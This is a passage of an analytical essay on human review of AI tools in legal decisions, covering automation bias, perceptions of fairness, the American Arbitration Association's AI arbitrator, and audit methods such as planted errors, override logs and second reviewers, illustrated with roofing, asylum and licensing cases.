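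Green also argues that oversight policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe. An agency that would never let an algorithm decide alone feels able to buy one if a person has to sign the result. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, even though someone more senior chose the tool and set the workload. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

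Green finds the same problem in the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that changes nothing, and that if the score does change sentences, its quality matters and the judge's discretion can't fix its flaws. Experiments also suggest that people who see a risk score give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, often without realising it. A judge could therefore find no error in the score and still pass a different sentence because of it.

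This argument is persuasive for risk scores, which a reviewer can't check at the time. It is weaker for tasks like the one in Los Angeles, where students who had cited evidence did better than students who didn't. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool that found staff overrode many of its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is also hard to reconcile with his claim that people defer too much, though it supports his claim that judges often override tools badly.

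Some of the overrides Green criticises may not be errors. He treats it as harmful when judges detain people the tool recommended releasing. It probably often is, but a judge may also disagree with the tool's designers about how much risk the public should bear.

Green says that governments should stop using an algorithm they can't trust without frequent overrides. That makes sense only if the people who would replace it do better. In the Los Angeles experiment, the AI alone made fewer mistakes than students alone, and the court's own staff had missed defects that should have ended claims. Rejecting the tool because it is imperfect could leave debtors worse off. But Green also wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The Los Angeles study is a small example of such evidence, and few of the tools now used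 in courts have anything similar.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a related gap in the AI Act. It requires developers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on reviewers' motivation and how their organisation arranges the work, which developers don't control. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce this duty, because proving that bias changed a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

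### Fair in appearance

Courts also want people to accept their decisions, and human review seems to help with that even if it catches no errors. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Either a person decided alone, an algorithm decided, or a person decided after seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

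Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer did very little. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's seminar summary of the project, explains that the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. The review fully reassured white and conservative participants but only partly reassured black liberals.

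An earlier experiment suggests that people sometimes do care how much the human contributes. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated machine predictions with high human involvement as the most fair and fully automated decisions as the least fair. These results may differ from the later ones because people expect less from a reviewer who is a judge, or because of how the researchers described the procedures.

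Participants in these studies rated decisions about other people, and someone who has just lost her home might be harder to reassure. But she would also know less than the participants did, because courts don't tell litigants how long a judge spent on a file. A nominal reviewer could therefore win trust without improving accuracy, a danger that Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". If the reviewer approves every recommendation, *c* and *o* are both zero and the final error rate equals the tool's. In Los Angeles, approving 30,000 requests at thirty seconds each would take 250 hours a year instead of 2,000, and many people might think the result is just as fair.

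## Designing human review for high-impact rulings

Whether a reviewer catches errors depends partly on when she sees the AI's answer, what she can check it against, and whether anyone can later find out what she did. The American Arbitration Association had to settle all three for its AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review.

### How the AI arbitrator works

Suppose a roofing firm claims $40,000 from a builder, who replies that the roof was late and leaks. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer pays a $2,500 filing fee, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If the builder refuses, the roofer gets the fee back, and any arbitration the two had already agreed to goes ahead as usual.

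By opting in, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The reference to revising was added after the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), which mentioned only reviewing, validating and finalising but already let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft.

The roofer then files its arguments and evidence, the builder answers and the roofer replies, with ten business days for each step. Neither the AI nor the arbitrator may consider anything else. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that parties often feel an arbitrator didn't understand their case. Commenting on the summaries lets them correct a misreading before it affects the result.

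The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. She has to disclose anything that might cast doubt on her impartiality, and the association replaces her if a party objects on those grounds. Accounts differ on when she is appointed. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts her appointment before the AI summarizes the whole case, while Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts it after the parties have commented. The rules don't specify the timing. Under them, the AI can draft the award only after the parties' feedback, and the arbitrator must finish within five business days of the feedback deadline. After that, she can correct only clerical, typing and calculation errors.

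The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the steps before the draft. The AI lists the key issues and the arbitrator edits the list. The AI then analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the AI writes the draft. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, so the roofer can point out that the AI misread an invoice, but only the arbitrator can correct a bad inference the AI draws from it.

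If Mondaq has the sequence right, the arbitrator's appointment, any objection to her and all her work on the file must fit into those five days. Mondaq also criticizes the association for not explaining how deeply she must review the case. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the association's general guidance tells arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources, but she must still decide how many exhibits to open.

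ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company, describes a smaller human role in aiADR, its service for small disputes. The AI makes the findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. The American arbitrator, by contrast, can change the questions before the AI answers them.

### What the savings figures rest on

The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time for its AI arbitrator. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), published three weeks before the launch, gave similar figures and attributed them to "early testing". The product page now calls them "early results". But the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the tool hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The original figures therefore can't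 have come from completed cases.

Independent evidence is missing. The product page lists five industry prizes for the tool, but not how many cases it has helped decide or how often arbitrators changed its drafts.

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association has also said cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised saving. The association's own timetable makes this look optimistic. If the roofer and the builder use all their time, the filings take 40 business days and the award another five, a total of nine weeks before the feedback stage.

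The tool handles only money claims between two parties. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers it "not suitable" for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. Mayer Brown points out that the documents-only limit removes cases that depend on credibility. These limits are sensible, but because of them, even an excellent record in roofing disputes would be weak evidence for using a similar system in asylum appeals.

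In 2026 the association extended the tool to commercial disputes, and it expects to extend it eventually to consumer and employment cases, where a party's consent may be less meaningful. It also announced the Resolution Simulator, which American Arbitration Association (2026) describes as using the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator to give one party a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert recommends it for trial runs. A builder could use it to practise its case on the system that will draft the award, and the human arbitrator would then be the only decision-maker who had not been part of that practice.

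### Deciding before the draft arrives

Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, says the arbitrator's task shifts from deciding the case from scratch to assessing an AI's reasoning. Arbitrators could do both by writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Most of the evidence for this comes from outside the courts. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced but didn't eliminate over-reliance, compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a court that asks its judges which design they prefer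 may pick a less effective one.

The main drawback is time, because the arbitrator has to read the file before she can answer. She may also become attached to her first answer and reject a correct analysis. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people tend to give their own estimates more weight than other people's advice. A hurried arbitrator can also type "builder probably liable" without opening an exhibit.

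The American Arbitration Association could add this step with little extra work. Its arbitrator already edits the list of issues before the AI analyses them. At that point, the software could prompt her for a provisional answer to each issue, with the exhibit that supports it, and hide the AI's analysis until she has answered.

### What the reviewer can check

An AI tool can also write the best case for each side instead of a single draft. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave car experts a high or low price for a used car and asked them what the car was worth. The price influenced their estimates less if they first had to list reasons why it might be wrong. In a dispute between a builder and a roofer, a well-argued case for the builder might help an arbitrator who is inclined towards the roofer in the same way.

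Giving the reviewer a written case for each side doubles the text to read and the citations to check. The method fails if the two cases aren't equally well written, because the reviewer may mistake better writing for a better case. It can also make a hopeless defence look credible. In an asylum appeal, it would give the government a polished argument for refusal that its own lawyers might never have made. A judge who relied on that argument would have to let the claimant answer it.

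Giving reviewers the source evidence has the best direct support. In the Los Angeles experiment, law students using AI with clickable quotes made fewer mistakes than students without AI. Someone has to build and maintain the links, though, and they don't help if the search misses the decisive page. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 warn that a page of case highlights may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page could think the claimant had made no argument, so she needs the complete file and not only the pages the software selected.

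### Planting errors and keeping logs

Courts rarely know what share of AI errors their reviewers catch, but they can find out by planting some. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a similar test in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were often misled.

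A court could test a reviewing officer with a planted error only where it knows the right answer. For example, it could change "hid in his uncle's cellar" to "stayed with his uncle" in a summary and see whether the officer notices, because the transcript shows what the claimant said. It couldn't do the same with a finding about whether the claimant is honest. Courts should plant errors in copies of closed cases. If a court puts one in a live file, the software must reveal it before any order takes effect.

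Audits that plant errors in AI outputs need more cases than a court might expect. If a judge catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 50 to nearly 90 per cent, which is too wide a range to rank her against a colleague. Pooling results from all the judges would give a much more precise estimate of the court's overall detection rate. The court also has to include correct outputs and count how many each judge wrongly rejects, because otherwise a judge could score well by rejecting everything.

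How often errors appear can also distort the result. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If one in five audit files contains a planted error, reviewers may do better than in real work with a reliable tool, where errors are rarer. Frequent planting may also usefully keep them alert, but the court would then be measuring attention that the audit itself produced. Designers can plant only the errors they can imagine, so reviewers may become very good at spotting fake cases and still miss a militia that the country report left out.

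Override logs record when a reviewer departs from the AI's output. They cost little and can show, for example, that a judge has accepted 400 recommendations in a row. But if reviewers have to give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is easier, especially if a supervisor reads the log. The log should include a short reason either way and keep the AI's original version, so that an auditor can see, for example, that a reviewer cut a proposed prison sentence from eight years to six and a half. Even then, reviewers can paste the same reason into every file. The controls can also malfunction. The American Arbitration Association's July update fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues.

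### Second reviewers and fresh appeals

If one reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and a second independently catches half of the rest, together they catch three-quarters. The second will probably catch fewer if she sees that a respected colleague has already signed the decision, or if both start from the same misleading summary. She should therefore see the evidence before the signed decision. Adding a second reviewer can nearly double the cost of human review, and it fails if each reviewer assumes the other will be careful.

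Reserving the second reviewer for severe outcomes saves staff time. The best evidence that this can work comes from a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 80,000 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those the AI scored as high-risk. In the other group, two radiologists normally read every scan. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists detected slightly more cancers in it. But asylum decisions have no equivalent of the later tests that can confirm a cancer. Courts should therefore assign second reviewers according to what the person stands to lose, not how confident the AI seems. A licensing office that double-checks only refusals will catch fewer wrongful approvals, which matters if it clears a dangerous driver.

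An appeal is a stronger safeguard if a new judge decides the facts again. EU law already requires this in asylum cases, where the court must examine the facts and the law as they stand when it decides. The AI arbitrator's rules offer no such appeal. A rehearing is the most expensive of these safeguards, and it doesn't help people who don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. It can also be less independent than it looks if the new judge begins with an AI summary of the refusal, because she may look for the weaknesses that the first official thought were there.

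### Three cases

The roofing dispute can show what these choices require when the documents are enough. In the second case, an asylum claimant says he hid from soldiers, and the government says he made this up. In the third, an English council wants to revoke a minicab driver's licence because passengers have accused him of driving aggressively.

| | Roofing claim | Asylum appeal | Driver's licence |
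|---|---|---|---|
| What AI may prepare | A chronology, the sums and a list of issues, then a draft once the arbitrator has noted her own answers | An index of the transcript, translation checks, country reports and a list of apparent contradictions with possible innocent explanations | The complaints in date order, the matching trip records and similar past decisions |
| What the person must do afresh | Read the contract and the exhibits that decide each issue, and check every authority | Hear the claimant, ask him about each contradiction and decide whether to believe him before seeing any draft | Decide which complaints are true and whether training or a suspension would protect passengers |
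| What record would prove it | Her dated notes, the AI's draft and a comparison with the signed award | A recording of the hearing, and reasons that link each finding to a passage in it | Separate dated notes by two officials, with reasons for rejecting each milder measure |

The roofer might have trouble getting that record. Under the rules, the American Arbitration Association gives parties copies of stored documents only if it decides that they aren't privileged or confidential. Parties also agree under the rules not to call the arbitrator as a witness, and there is good reason to protect her from questioning by the losing side. The association could still have an independent auditor compare a sample of drafts and notes with the signed awards, and publish how often arbitrators changed the result.

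In the asylum appeal, the recording can prove that the judge asked the claimant why he "stayed" with his uncle and heard him explain that he was hiding, but not that she was right to disbelieve him. The AI shouldn't draft her credibility finding, even after she has made it, because it could supply respectable reasons that she never had. She can use the AI afterwards to check whether she overlooked anything in the transcript.

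The driver's case involves both disputed facts and a question of proportionality. Software might group eleven complaints as "aggressive driving" when eight are about late pickups, so the council has to read what each passenger wrote. It then has to explain why nothing short of revocation would be enough. The driver can appeal to the magistrates' court, which hears the evidence again but gives weight to the council's decision. If the council merely signed an AI draft, the magistrates could give that weight to the draft. They should see the two officials' notes before deciding how much weight the decision deserves.

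### Does careful review defeat the purpose?

One objection is that all this reading cancels out the time and money AI saves. People turn to these systems because courts are slow and expensive, and making someone wait three years for a perfect hearing is also an injustice. The arbitrator's careful notes don't help a roofer who can't afford to bring a claim.

In the roofing case, the objection is stronger about money than about time. The timetable is 45 business days, up to 40 of them for the parties' filings, and two more days for the arbitrator would lengthen it by about 4 per cent. But three extra hours of her time at, say, $400 an hour would cost $1,200, nearly half of the $2,500 fee. If the advertised savings of 35 to 45 per cent refer to that fee, an ordinary case would cost roughly $3,850 to $4,550, and the extra hours would use up more than half of the saving. Two businesses could reasonably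 choose a lighter review for a small claim, as long as the association tells them how many planted errors such a review usually misses.

A public body has more room for human review, because it can use the time saved on easy cases to review severe ones. Suppose AI saves an hour on each of 1,000 cases. If 100 of them have severe consequences and each gets four extra hours of review, 600 hours remain. If 250 have severe consequences, the extra review uses all the time saved. An asylum tribunal could easily reach that point, because almost every refusal has severe consequences.

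Even then, the best reply is that the queue would be no longer than it was before the tribunal bought the software, and fewer people would be wrongly deported. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the tribunal could have used the same hours to shorten the queue. But the tribunal can often reduce the harm of waiting. For example, a driver in England can normally keep working while he appeals, so a second review does him little harm unless the council decides that public safety requires it to revoke his licence immediately.

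Waiting is much worse for an asylum claimant whose children are still in the town where soldiers searched for him. He needs the judge to be able to grant his appeal on the day she hears it, and to need a second reviewer only if she intends to refuse.
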